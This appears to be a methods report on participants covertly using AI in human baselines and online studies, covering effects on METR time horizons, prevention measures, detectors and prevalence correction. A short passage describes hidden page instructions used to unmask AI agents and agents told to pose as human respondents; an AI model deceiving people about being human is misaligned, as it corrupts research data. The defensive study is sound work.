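If every task length is divided by 1.23, the time horizon falls by the same factor. METR models an agent's chance of success as σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the task length, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero, so the agent succeeds half the time when t equals h. Dividing every t by 1.23 lowers every log t by the same amount, so the curve fits the results exactly as well as before if h is also divided by 1.23.

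Because time horizons grow by doubling, it is convenient to express the error in doublings. A factor of s^r is r × log₂ s doublings, which here is 0.3. Multiplying by the doubling time converts this into months of progress:

apparent delay = r × log₂ s × doubling time

Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026. At that rate, the error would make a model look about as capable as one from a month earlier (0.3 × 3.6 months). At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues originally found, the difference would be about two months. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons on a different set of machine-learning problems, supports the same direction of error. Its baseline is a median AI researcher working without AI, but its times are a language model's estimates rather than measurements.

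With an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean, making a random 30% of runs twice as fast would shorten the task by 15% instead of 19%, and the delay would be about 0.8 months. The effect would also depend on whose runs were sped up, because halving an eight-hour time lowers an ordinary average more than halving a two-hour time. Both changes lower a geometric mean by the same amount.

The twofold speedup is only a guess, and the real figure would vary by task. When Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings, they found that on short tasks people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. If AI doubles a person's speed on only half of a task, they finish the whole task 1.33 times as fast. The saving could be much bigger on longer tasks. In METR's comparison of two Claude models, people with the newer one worked about 1.8 times as fast as people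 with the older one. Someone who handed a whole task to an agent could save even more time, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The table gives the apparent delay in months, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Speed with AI | 10% of runs | 30% of runs | 60% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 times as fast | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Twice as fast | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
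| Five times as fast | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The formula doesn't account for AI turning a failed attempt into a successful one, which adds a run to the average that METR would otherwise have dropped. If that run was slow, the average could even rise. The formula also doesn't apply to METR's eight-hour research tasks, where AI help raises the pass mark instead.

Covert AI use concentrated on the longest tasks would make progress look slower, but METR has timed people on few of those. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Covert use would directly shorten only the measured times, so it would lower the horizons of older models, which depend on shorter tasks, more than those of the newest models. Progress would then look slightly faster than it was. Covert use could also affect some of the estimates,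 because METR based them on measured times for similar tasks.

In both cases the distortion is limited. A year at the current rate contains about 3.3 doublings, so an error of 0.3 doublings at one end changes the growth measured over that year by about 9%. Over METR's whole range of task lengths, a factor of roughly 10,000 or 13 doublings, the same error changes measured growth by about 2%. METR makes the same general point about errors in human times that vary with task length. In its post, Tom Cunningham, who also works there, warns that wrong estimates for the long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

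For an individual model, a month's delay is small compared with the other uncertainties. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings. According to ErnestScribbler, counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%, more than correcting for the hypothetical 30% of covert runs would. But METR (2026) tentatively estimated that removing random error in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%.

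People's speeds already vary so much that METR couldn't count on noticing the covert runs from the times alone, so the evidence would have to come from the recordings. METR's analysis implies that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about 2.7 of the task's true length. If 30% of the runs were covert and twice as fast, that factor would grow only to about 2.9.

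## Recruiting and supervising people so that they work without AI

If researchers hire people online for a task that AI does well and don't mention AI, about a third of the answers may come from a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) measured this in two studies on Prolific in July 2023, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. In the first, they paid more than 160 workers £9 an hour to summarise a medical abstract in at least 100 words. They then ran the summaries through a classifier trained to recognise AI text. Using three ways of counting its results, they estimated that between 33% and 35% of the summaries came from AI.

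Three weeks later they randomly split 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of reducing AI use. Some workers got no instruction about AI, some got a mild request to write "in your own words", and some got a direct ban with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. Some could copy the abstract as ordinary text, some saw it as an image, and some worked on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The table shows the estimated share of AI-written summaries in each group, with a margin of error of roughly four to seven points.

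| Request | Ordinary text | Abstract as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct ban | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The direct ban combined with either obstacle cut AI use by 43%, while no single measure cut it by more than about a fifth. Across all the groups, every measure except the mild request had a statistically significant effect. Even with the best combinations, about one summary in six was still an AI summary, the same share that moved the AI from first place to eleventh in the invented study above. The true share may be lower, because stricter signs of AI use, such as finishing faster than anyone could plausibly read and type, identified nobody in the group that was told not to use AI and could not paste.

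The ban seems to have reduced admissions of AI use more than AI use itself. Among workers with ordinary text, it lowered the classifier's estimate of AI use by about an eighth, but the share who admitted using AI fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. The researchers had promised not to penalize workers for admitting it, but the promise came after the warning about monitoring, and some workers may not have believed it.

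The summaries that the classifier marked as AI-written resembled one another more than the human ones did. They also kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for the human ones, so covert AI use would have raised the human score on this task. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the published version of the study, reports that the ban itself lowered quality slightly. Workers who read the ban kept fewer key terms, and the result was similar among summaries that looked human-written. The researchers guess that the ban made people wary of reusing phrases from the abstract. If so, a ban on AI can make honest participants perform worse than they normally would, and the instructions should also list what people may still do.

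All of this evidence concerns the AI of 2023. ChatGPT could not read images until that September, so showing the text as an image was a bigger obstacle then than it is now. The task was also unusually tempting to do with AI. Denison (2023), in *LLM use in research*, an article for Prolific, notes that it wasn't typical of studies on the platform. Prolific has a commercial reason to say this, but the researchers also say they chose the task because it is laborious for people and easy for AI. Many benchmark questions are like this too, so the figure of a third may be a better guide to human baselines than to opinion surveys.

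### Newer figures

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) asked 155 researchers about their experience between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen answers that they attributed to AI. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. These figures don't measure how many workers used AI, and researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond. Of the 44 who had seen suspected AI answers, 31 had seen them despite taking precautions, most often warnings and attention checks (questions meant to catch people who aren't reading). Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in part of the survey.

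Workers' own reports give a figure close to the one from 2023. Simone Zhang of New York University and two colleagues surveyed about 800 Prolific users, and nearly a third said they had used AI in some of their survey work, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Someone who used it once in fifty surveys would count towards that third, so the share in any one survey could be much lower. Xu and Malkin, for example, flagged 8% of Prolific participants in their basic survey and only 2% in a version twice as long.

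Participants who have an AI agent complete a whole survey still seem rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies looked like the work of an agent, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that agents could complete surveys undetected, objected that outsiders can't check the detector. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so a less selective sample might contain more agents. It wasn't designed to count people who paste single answers from a chatbot, which is the more common problem in the other studies.

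Researchers planning an online baseline on a well-run platform can therefore expect between a few per cent and a third of participants to use AI if nobody stops them. Higher figures are more likely when the task is tedious and AI does it well.

### Measures from cheap to costly

The choice of platform costs almost nothing and may matter more than any instruction. Xu and Malkin found a gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk that was far larger than the effect of any measure in the 2023 experiment. About 41% of their Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

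**Instructions with reasons.** Xu and Malkin showed one group on Prolific a page explaining that they needed the real opinions of real people, and asked participants to agree to work without AI. They flagged none of the 50 people in this group, compared with 4 out of 50 without the page. The difference could be due to chance, since a true rate as high as 6% would produce no cases in 50 about one time in twenty. Some people who had agreed not to use AI might also have retyped its answers from a phone, which the study's method would miss. Xu and Malkin didn't test the explanation separately from the request, but an explanation takes little effort to add, and people have more reason to comply if they know that AI answers would make the results useless.

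Instructions not to use AI also stop some agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial browser agents attempt the survey 30 times each. Claude's agent completed the basic survey 17 times but never completed the version that asked for no AI. Perplexity's agent completed the basic survey 21 times and the no-AI version 7 times, and Gemini's refused both every time. A participant can avoid these refusals by using an agent that refuses less often. Velutharambath and colleagues also warn that mentioning AI may give some people the idea of using it.

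A ban on AI also drives away people who rely on it, as happened in METR's experiment with software developers. Some developers who took part were less likely to finish the tasks METR assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The people who leave may be better or worse than average at working unaided, so researchers should record how many refuse and ask how often they normally use AI.

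**Fixed pay.** If pay doesn't depend on the score, participants can't earn more by using AI to get better answers. A fixed fee per task still rewards them for saving time, but an hourly wage does not. Saving time may not be the main reason people use AI, though. In the 2023 experiment, workers who admitted using AI spent about 22% less time on the task, but the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using it typically took longer than everyone else. They may have wanted to save effort, and no pay scheme removes that motive.

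A higher fixed fee can also keep people in a study who would otherwise refuse to work without AI. Because the fee rewards them for taking part and following the rules, it doesn't tempt them to raise their scores with AI. METR cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour between its two experiments and thinks this contributed to the refusals, although it mainly blames developers' higher expectations of AI. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay.

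**Tasks that block pasting.** Blocking copy and paste stops the quickest way of using a chatbot, but people can still photograph the screen and retype the reply. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI. Useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation, replaced some of the AI use and came from 29.4% of participants. About 14% sent no typing data, probably because they had switched off the script that blocked pasting. Claude's agent typed its answers instead of pasting them and completed 18 of 30 attempts.

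Blocking pasting also inconveniences honest people who draft their answers elsewhere, and it removes the paste logs, which are among the best evidence of AI use. Showing text as an image shuts out people who use screen readers. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and recording it, which seems right for online studies. Tasks that require many quick actions, such as video games, can prevent AI use more thoroughly, because the player would have to describe each new screen to the chatbot. That protection will weaken as agents get better at operating computers.

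A screen recording shows any chatbot a participant opens on the computer, as well as AI summaries in search results and suggestions in a code editor. METR also records sound, which would pick up someone talking to a voice assistant. Neither recording shows a participant silently reading from a phone, so a reviewer could notice only indirect signs, such as a long pause followed by a finished answer.

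The main drawback of screen recording is the time it takes to review. Two hundred 90-minute sessions produce 300 hours of video, and watching a random tenth still takes 30 hours. Recording also changes who takes part, because some people don't want strangers to see their screens and others can't show confidential material on a work computer. Xu and Malkin suggest recording only as a last resort for opinion surveys, though they didn't test it. For a benchmark with a few dozen well-paid experts, recording is a reasonable condition of the job.

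**Locked-down devices.** Universities already use browsers that block other programs and websites during an exam, and Xu and Malkin suggest that survey platforms offer something similar. A locked browser prevents AI use on that computer, so organisers don't have to look for it in hours of video, but participants can still use AI on a phone. If the rules allow internet search, the organisers also have to approve a list of websites and keep AI features off the search pages. Participants have to install intrusive software that may not run on older computers. Lending them prepared laptops avoids the installation but adds the cost of the laptops and usually of shipping.

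Velutharambath and colleagues propose a restriction that is easier to impose: letting people take part only on their phones. Switching between apps on a phone is slower than using two windows on a computer, although the AI assistants built into phones are reducing that advantage. Participants are also already using the phone they might otherwise have cheated with. The restriction suits short questions but would be impractical for programming.

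**Supervised rooms.** Supervision in person is the only good way to stop participants from using a second phone, and it works only if staff collect phones at the door and check what is on each desk. People who bring their own laptops and have internet access can still open a chatbot when nobody is looking at their screen. Participants can also describe the problems to people in later sessions, so organisers who repeat a test should vary the problems. Testing in person limits the sample to people who live nearby, can travel and are free at the right time. Some of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues have given up on large online samples and prefer small in-house groups whose work they can check.

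### Two baselines collected in person

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, held a competition to get a human baseline for FrontierMath, its test of very hard mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* announced the event, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025. Its *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about forty people took part, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams of four or five. The teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use their laptops to search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team.

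The average team solved 19% of the problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. One problem is worth 4.3 percentage points, so if every team had used AI to solve one more, the average team would have beaten the model. Epoch AI says that AI was banned but not how the organisers enforced the ban. Working in teams gave some protection, since anyone who cheated would have had to fool several teammates or persuade them to go along with it, although the teammates also shared an interest in winning.

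Holding the event in one city affected the result, because most participants came from the Boston area, which has few specialists in analysis, a major branch of mathematics. The organisers had chosen advanced problems from four other fields to suit the participants, but no team had an expert in all four. Epoch AI therefore considers the 19% average somewhat too low. The human score is 35% if a problem counts as solved when any team solved it, but this gives people eight attempts and the model one.

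The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle benchmarks meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the second version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of 407 members of the public between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants worked individually at computers in a conference room, at most 34 at a time. They earned between $115 and $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. At least two people solved each puzzle in the final set, and 75% of human attempts at those puzzles succeeded.

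Chollet and colleagues describe the room and the pay but mention no rule on AI. The lack of a rule mattered little at the time, because none of the models they tested scored above 3%, and anyone who copied a chatbot's answers would have done worse. They supervised people mainly to get reliable scores under consistent conditions. Supervision had a similar purpose for the third version, which consists of small games without instructions. Only a player's first attempt shows how quickly they learn, and the ARC Prize Foundation couldn't be sure that online players hadn't practised anonymously before logging in.

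ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 people who played the games in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt per game, and the organisers never mentioned AI testing. This kept people's feelings about AI from affecting how hard they tried. It would also make a ban on AI difficult to explain, but organisers can ban phones and other websites in general without mentioning AI.

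François Chollet, who created the benchmark, wrote on the forum Hacker News (as fchollet) that many of the testers were unemployed or under-employed. He contrasted them with the PhD-level experts in other baselines. The testers suit a benchmark that ordinary people should find easy, but they were all people who could spend 90 minutes at a testing centre for about $130, and busy professionals might do better or worse.

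Supervising people in person costs several times as much as testing them online, judging by two studies that used ARC benchmarks. *H-ARC* (2024) tested people online on the first benchmark and recruited 1,732 Mechanical Turk workers at $10 each, or about $2 per completed puzzle. Base pay for the in-person tests of ARC-AGI-2 was about $5 per attempted puzzle, before bonuses, staff and rent. A team that can afford to run frontier models on a large benchmark can usually afford in-person supervision too.

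### Performance bonuses

All of these baselines offered money for good results. Epoch AI's top three teams won prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400. *ARCANA* (October 2026), a reasoning benchmark, pays its human testers a small bonus for every correct answer. Without a reward, people may not try hard, and a baseline set by people who aren't trying makes the AI look better than it is. Where AI is ahead of people, covert AI use has the opposite effect, so organisers who drop bonuses to discourage cheating may replace one error with another.

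None of these researchers tested whether changing the bonus changed AI use, so their work doesn't show how much a bonus adds to cheating. They found that bonuses distort behaviour in other ways. Kwa and colleagues report that METR's bonuses encouraged contractors to guess quickly, or to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Measured the same way as an AI agent, the contractors had a time horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the payment scheme. In the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, a few people rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones to try more of the easy ones, and the organisers excluded their sessions.

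When participants earn a bonus for each problem solved, a large base fee discourages cheating because they have more to lose if caught. Suppose a session pays $130 plus $5 for each problem solved. An honest participant solves 10 problems and earns $180, while one who uses AI solves 16 and earns $210 if not caught. If the organisers catch a cheat with probability p and pay that person nothing, the cheat earns (1 − p) × $210 on average, which is less than $180 once p is above one in seven. If the base fee were only $10, the honest participant would earn $60 and an uncaught cheat $90, so the organisers would have to catch more than one cheat in three to make cheating unprofitable.

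Withholding pay is fair only when the evidence is strong, such as a screen recording that shows a chatbot. A suspicious writing style isn't enough, and Velutharambath and colleagues point out that penalising workers on unreliable signs raises ethical problems. Organisers can also pay the base fee, without the bonus, to anyone who admits using AI. This gives workers a reason to be honest without making AI use profitable.

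Bonuses are therefore reasonable in a supervised room but risky online. Online studies do better with good hourly pay, plus at most a small bonus for reaching a modest score. Prizes for the top few are the riskiest, because they most tempt the strongest competitors to use AI, and a comparison with the best human depends on those competitors' scores. *H-ARC* used a more careful design, paying a $1 bonus only if the participant had solved one randomly chosen puzzle and adequately described the solution. In 2024 a description was some evidence that the person understood the answer, but a current chatbot can write the description too.

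## Detecting covert AI use and estimating how common it was

Researchers seem to catch very little of the AI use in their studies. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 study submissions by the same workers. ChatGPT had supplied or shaped an answer in about 7,100 of the submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of these for payment, about the same share as for the rest. In 60 cases the chat showed that the study banned AI, and the researchers paid for all 60. Some researchers may have suspected AI use and paid anyway, but most probably didn't notice it.

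A detection method's *sensitivity* is the share of AI users it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-users it leaves unflagged. Even if a method is too unreliable to judge one person, organisers who know both rates can use it to estimate how many people in a group used AI.

### Paste and keystroke logs

A script on the test page can record key presses, copying, pasting, the pasted text and each switch to another window. The main sign of AI use is text that appears in an answer without enough key presses to account for it. A single paste is weak evidence, since 30.7% of Xu and Malkin's participants copied or pasted something. Xu and Malkin therefore flagged people who had copied survey text and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or who had pasted something for every open question. They wrote these rules after reading the data and had no independent record of who had used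 AI, so the rules' sensitivity and specificity are unknown.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) added a manual check. Its script flagged Prolific participants who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answers. The researchers then checked whether each flagged person's key presses could have produced the final answer. About 9% of 928 participants submitted text they apparently hadn't typed. This is strong evidence that the text came from somewhere else, though the source could have been another person rather than AI. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations above the others, enough to distort a human baseline badly.

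Window switches are much weaker evidence. A rule based on them agreed with Xu and Malkin's main flags for 79.9% of participants, but a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 77%, because the main flags covered only 46 of 199 people. Speed is no better as evidence. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users were typically slower than everyone else, although 28 of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen suspected AI answers took unusually fast completion as a sign.

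Logs miss people who read an answer on another device and type it in. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends also recording the time between key presses and the use of the backspace key, because very even typing may come from a machine. Xu and Malkin looked at typing rhythms and found nothing suspicious. Paste logs also catch only some AI agents. Of the nine that Rilla and colleagues tested, two pasted on every run and seven never did. Above all, logs are of little use when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice option, as it is in many benchmarks. More than half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included such answers.

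### The 2023 Mechanical Turk study

Veselovsky and colleagues combined keystroke logs with a text classifier. In June 2023 they repeated a task from a 2019 experiment on how information gets lost as people pass it on. Mechanical Turk workers read one of 16 abstracts from a medical journal and summarised it in about 100 words. Forty-four workers wrote 48 summaries, and the researchers removed two duplicates.

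GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained a classifier for this task. Their human examples were the 16 abstracts and 128 summaries from the original experiment, which predated ChatGPT. For the AI examples, they gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and generated 320 summaries. The classifier labelled 99% of the test examples correctly, and 97% when the summaries were of abstracts that were not in its training data.

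The classifier gave each of the 46 new summaries a probability of having been written by AI. It put 21 summaries (46%) at 50% or higher and 15 (33%) at 98% or higher. The published range of 33–46% therefore reflects only the choice of threshold. Including sampling error widens the range to 20–61%.

The researchers checked the results against the keystroke logs, which the classifier had not used. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked all five as human. Of 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract, it marked 10 as AI-written. The evidence is reassuring but thin, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human texts would still get all five typed summaries right about one time in twenty.

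The percentages come from one platform and one task that was tempting to do with AI, about six months after ChatGPT's release. The method is still useful to anyone who can get answers to the same task from people who certainly had no AI, either from old data or from a small supervised group. Choosing AI answers to train the classifier is harder than it was in 2023, when the researchers could assume that most workers who used AI used ChatGPT. Participants now choose among many models, and a classifier trained on one model's answers may miss another's.

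### General AI-text detectors

Most researchers still rely on their own reading. Velutharambath and colleagues' respondents cited an AI-like style as a sign of AI use as often as they cited speed, and only 5 of the 44 used an automated detector. Xu and Malkin had two people read every answer. The readers missed 11 participants whom the logs and self-reports had flagged, and suspected 6 others.

Automated detectors are now very good on long texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested detectors on 36,427 documents in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model with a simple prompt, and the specialised detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. One co-author works for Pangram's maker, but *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found a similarly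 low false-positive rate. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before AI text became common, while a free detector flagged 1,593 of them, or 8%. Pangram caught 71% of the AI writing in non-English texts, and the free detector caught 36%. Organisers should therefore test a detector on pre-ChatGPT text of the same kind and language before they trust it.

The documents in Desai and colleagues' test averaged 751 words, while answers in a human baseline may be a sentence long. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six detectors on answers from three surveys that predate modern chatbots, and on AI imitations of them. The best detectors ranked a fully AI-written answer as more AI-like than a human one about 80–90% of the time (guessing would give 50%). They did much worse on human answers that an AI had revised. When an AI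 agent imitated a particular respondent throughout a survey, most results were close to guessing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of people, the best detectors found 12% of the agents. A new method that looks across all of a respondent's answers, including how much their lengths vary, found 28%. Wang and colleagues did not test Pangram or the newest general models, which might do better.

AI detectors are more likely to catch someone who has only used AI to polish their English than someone who disguises AI-written text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on research abstracts from 2013–2015. Neither flagged any of the originals. After an AI had reworded the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. But when the researchers put AI-written abstracts through software that disguises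 AI text, each detector missed at least 96% of them.

A participant can also take an answer from AI and reword it. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who had supplied a text's ideas and who had written its sentences. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI ideas in 98% of the texts that people had written from them, while the other leading commercial models did so in 30–80%. These texts were stories, whose plots can be recognisably AI-like. AI ideas may be harder to detect in answers to chemistry questions, because the correct answer is the same whether a person or an AI supplies it.

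False positives also add up when a detector checks several answers per person. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found higher false-positive rates for applicants than for individual essays, since each applicant submitted several. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human answers and its errors are independent, it will flag nearly 10% of honest people who write ten answers each.

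### Hidden instructions and odd questions

Some checks try to detect AI agents by hiding an instruction on the page that people can't see but software can read, such as a request to use a particular word in the answer. In Rilla and colleagues' tests, one version caught five of the nine agents on every run, while other versions caught almost none. The four agents that the successful version missed were all closed commercial products. Hidden text can also mislead honest participants who are blind, because their screen readers may read it aloud.

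Other checks use questions that people and AI tend to answer differently. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one person among all the others. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected users said "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others said "round" or "circle". An answer like "sphere" is not enough reason to withhold someone's pay, so these questions are useful only for estimating how common AI use was in the group.

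A video-based attention check separated people from agents more cleanly. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific participants passed the check, compared with 17% of agent runs. Prolific's own detector did better still, according to Retraction Watch, flagging all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. But with a sample of only 124 people, the detector could still wrongly flag about 2% of human responses. On most platforms it flagged fewer than 1% of responses, so all of those could have come from people.

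*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) found much higher figures with different tests. In person, 2.4% of people failed them, compared with between 6% and 41% on seven online platforms. Some of the online failures may have come from inattentive people, who are probably more common online than in a supervised room.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complain that researchers often confuse agents that complete surveys with people who ask a chatbot for help. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction matters for human baselines. The main worry is a participant who works honestly through most of a test and asks a chatbot about the hardest problems. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 40% of the AI-assisted submissions contained only one exchange with ChatGPT. An odd question elsewhere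 in the test would miss these people.

### Screen review

An open chatbot in a screen recording is direct evidence of AI use, and the reviewer can see which problem the participant used it for. A visible AI summary is weaker evidence, because the participant may not have read it. Even a full review of the recordings undercounts AI use, because it misses use on phones.

### Confession without penalty

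After the study, organisers can ask participants whether they used AI and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. The question is easy to add, and organisers learn more from a confession than from a detector's score if the participant also says which problems AI helped with. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% of Xu and Malkin's participants said they had used AI, and the paste rules had already flagged nine in ten of them. On Prolific, nobody admitted it. Confessions therefore give only a minimum estimate of AI use, and even that may be too high if careless participants tick boxes at random.

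Some AI agents disclose AI use more readily than people do. In Xu and Malkin's tests, Claude's agent correctly named itself in 33 of 35 completed surveys, and Perplexity's agent reported using AI in 27 of 28. Only one of the nine agents that Rilla and colleagues tested regularly disclosed AI use, but the researchers had told the agents to pose as people.

A *list experiment* estimates how many people have done something without asking anyone to admit to it individually. Participants see several statements and report only how many are true of them. A random half see an extra statement, such as one about having used AI in a study. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people for whom that statement is true. Sehgal and colleagues tried this with about 2,000 Prolific workers and estimated that 14% had used AI in a study at some point. When they asked about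 500 other workers directly, 11% said they had. The gap between 14% and 11% could be due to chance. In a study of 200 people, a list experiment would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

Both figures are probably too low. Of the 408 workers whose chats Sehgal and colleagues could read, 68% had used ChatGPT in at least one study. All 408 used ChatGPT weekly, as did about 63% of the workers in the survey. If the weekly users in the survey behaved like the 408, at least 43% of all surveyed workers had used AI in a study. However, the 408 workers who donated their chats had completed about 1,750 submissions each on average, so they had many chances to use it at least once.

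Chat histories are better evidence than confessions, but they cover only one service, and three-quarters of the donors also used other chatbots. In these histories, only 1% of submissions, mostly to ordinary studies, involved ChatGPT, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those submissions. A baseline with a few dozen participants may therefore depend on whether it includes a heavy user.

### From flags to prevalence

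The people a detector flags include real AI users and honest people it has flagged by mistake. If c is the prevalence, then

share flagged = c × sensitivity + (1 − c) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for c gives

c = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the researchers in the invented study of 200 people use a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and it flags 34 people (17%). The estimated prevalence is (0.17 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 16%, or 32 people.

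| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Did not use AI | 8 | 160 | 168 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

The detector flags almost the right number of people, but about a quarter of them didn't use AI, and it misses six who did. The researchers can still correct the average. The observed mean was 44 and people who used AI averaged 65, so the mixture formula gives an unaided mean of (44 − 0.16 × 65) / 0.84, or 40.

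The estimate is uncertain. With 200 participants, the flagged share has a margin of error of about 5 points, which puts the prevalence between 9% and 23% and the corrected mean between 42 and 38. The specificity also has to be measured, which adds error. If the researchers test the detector on 100 people who certainly didn't use AI, the result has a margin of about 4 points, and that alone moves the estimated prevalence between 11% and 20%. Bristol Vaccine Centre, which uses the same formula for medical tests, warns that exact values for sensitivity and specificity are very hard to obtain, and that the formula doesn't work when the flagged share is outside the range those values allow. With a specificity of 80%, for example, the formula would give the invented study a prevalence of minus 5%.

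Correcting for false positives matters most on the platforms in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* where few people failed the tests. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of humans, a 6% failure rate implies that 3.7% of respondents were agents, while a 41% failure rate implies 39.5%.

A detector's error rates, measured in a supervised room on people whose AI use is known, may not hold online. Xu and Malkin ran a pilot in which 88 student volunteers either used AI or did not, as instructed. The students behaved differently from online workers, who often visited other websites during the survey.

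Researchers with screen recordings can estimate AI use without knowing the detector's sensitivity or specificity by reviewing a sample. Suppose they watch all 34 flagged recordings and a random 40 of the other 166, and find AI use in 26 of the flagged recordings and one of the 40. One in 40 implies about 4 AI users among the 166, for a total of 30, or 15% of the 200. The researchers have watched 74 recordings instead of 200, but the estimate of 4 is very rough.

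### What to do with flagged data

Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen suspected AI answers, 57% excluded them, 27% kept them with a label, 25% analysed them separately, and 14% kept them without special treatment. Some did more than one of these. The table compares the main options in the invented study.

| Treatment | Human mean (true unaided mean: 40) |
|---|---|
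| Keep everyone | 44 |
| Exclude the 34 flagged, if the 8 honest ones are typical | 41 |
| Exclude the 34 flagged, if the 8 honest ones are the best | 39.9 |
| The same, with a detector that misses no AI users | 38.9 |
| Keep everyone and correct the average | 40 |

The effect of **exclusion** depends on which honest people the detector flags, and they may well be among the most able. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long and academic words got higher AI scores, and the people Xu and Malkin flagged had written more polished and detailed answers than others. Skilled people who write formal, thorough answers produce text with the same features. Reviewers may also look harder at anyone with a surprisingly high score on the task.

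If the eight honest people are the best of the 168, excluding them lowers the baseline and makes the AI look better. In the third row of the table, the mean is almost right only because the six missed AI users raise it by about as much as excluding the eight lowers it. A detector that also caught those six would leave a mean of 38.9. The effect on claims about the best human is much larger, because the best honest score would fall from about 67 to about 56 and the top places would probably go to AI users the detector had missed.

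Excluding participants who used AI can also change who the sample represents. On Prolific, participants who were male, Black, Republican, college-educated or new to the platform were more likely to say they had used AI for writing, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Removing everyone who admits using AI would leave too few people from these groups.

**Analysis both ways** means reporting the result with and without the flagged people. Here the AI's lead would be 26 points with everyone and 29 without the flagged people, so a claim that it leads by more than 20 points holds either way. The true lead is 30 points, higher than both figures, because excluding the flagged people removes only some of the AI users from the sample.

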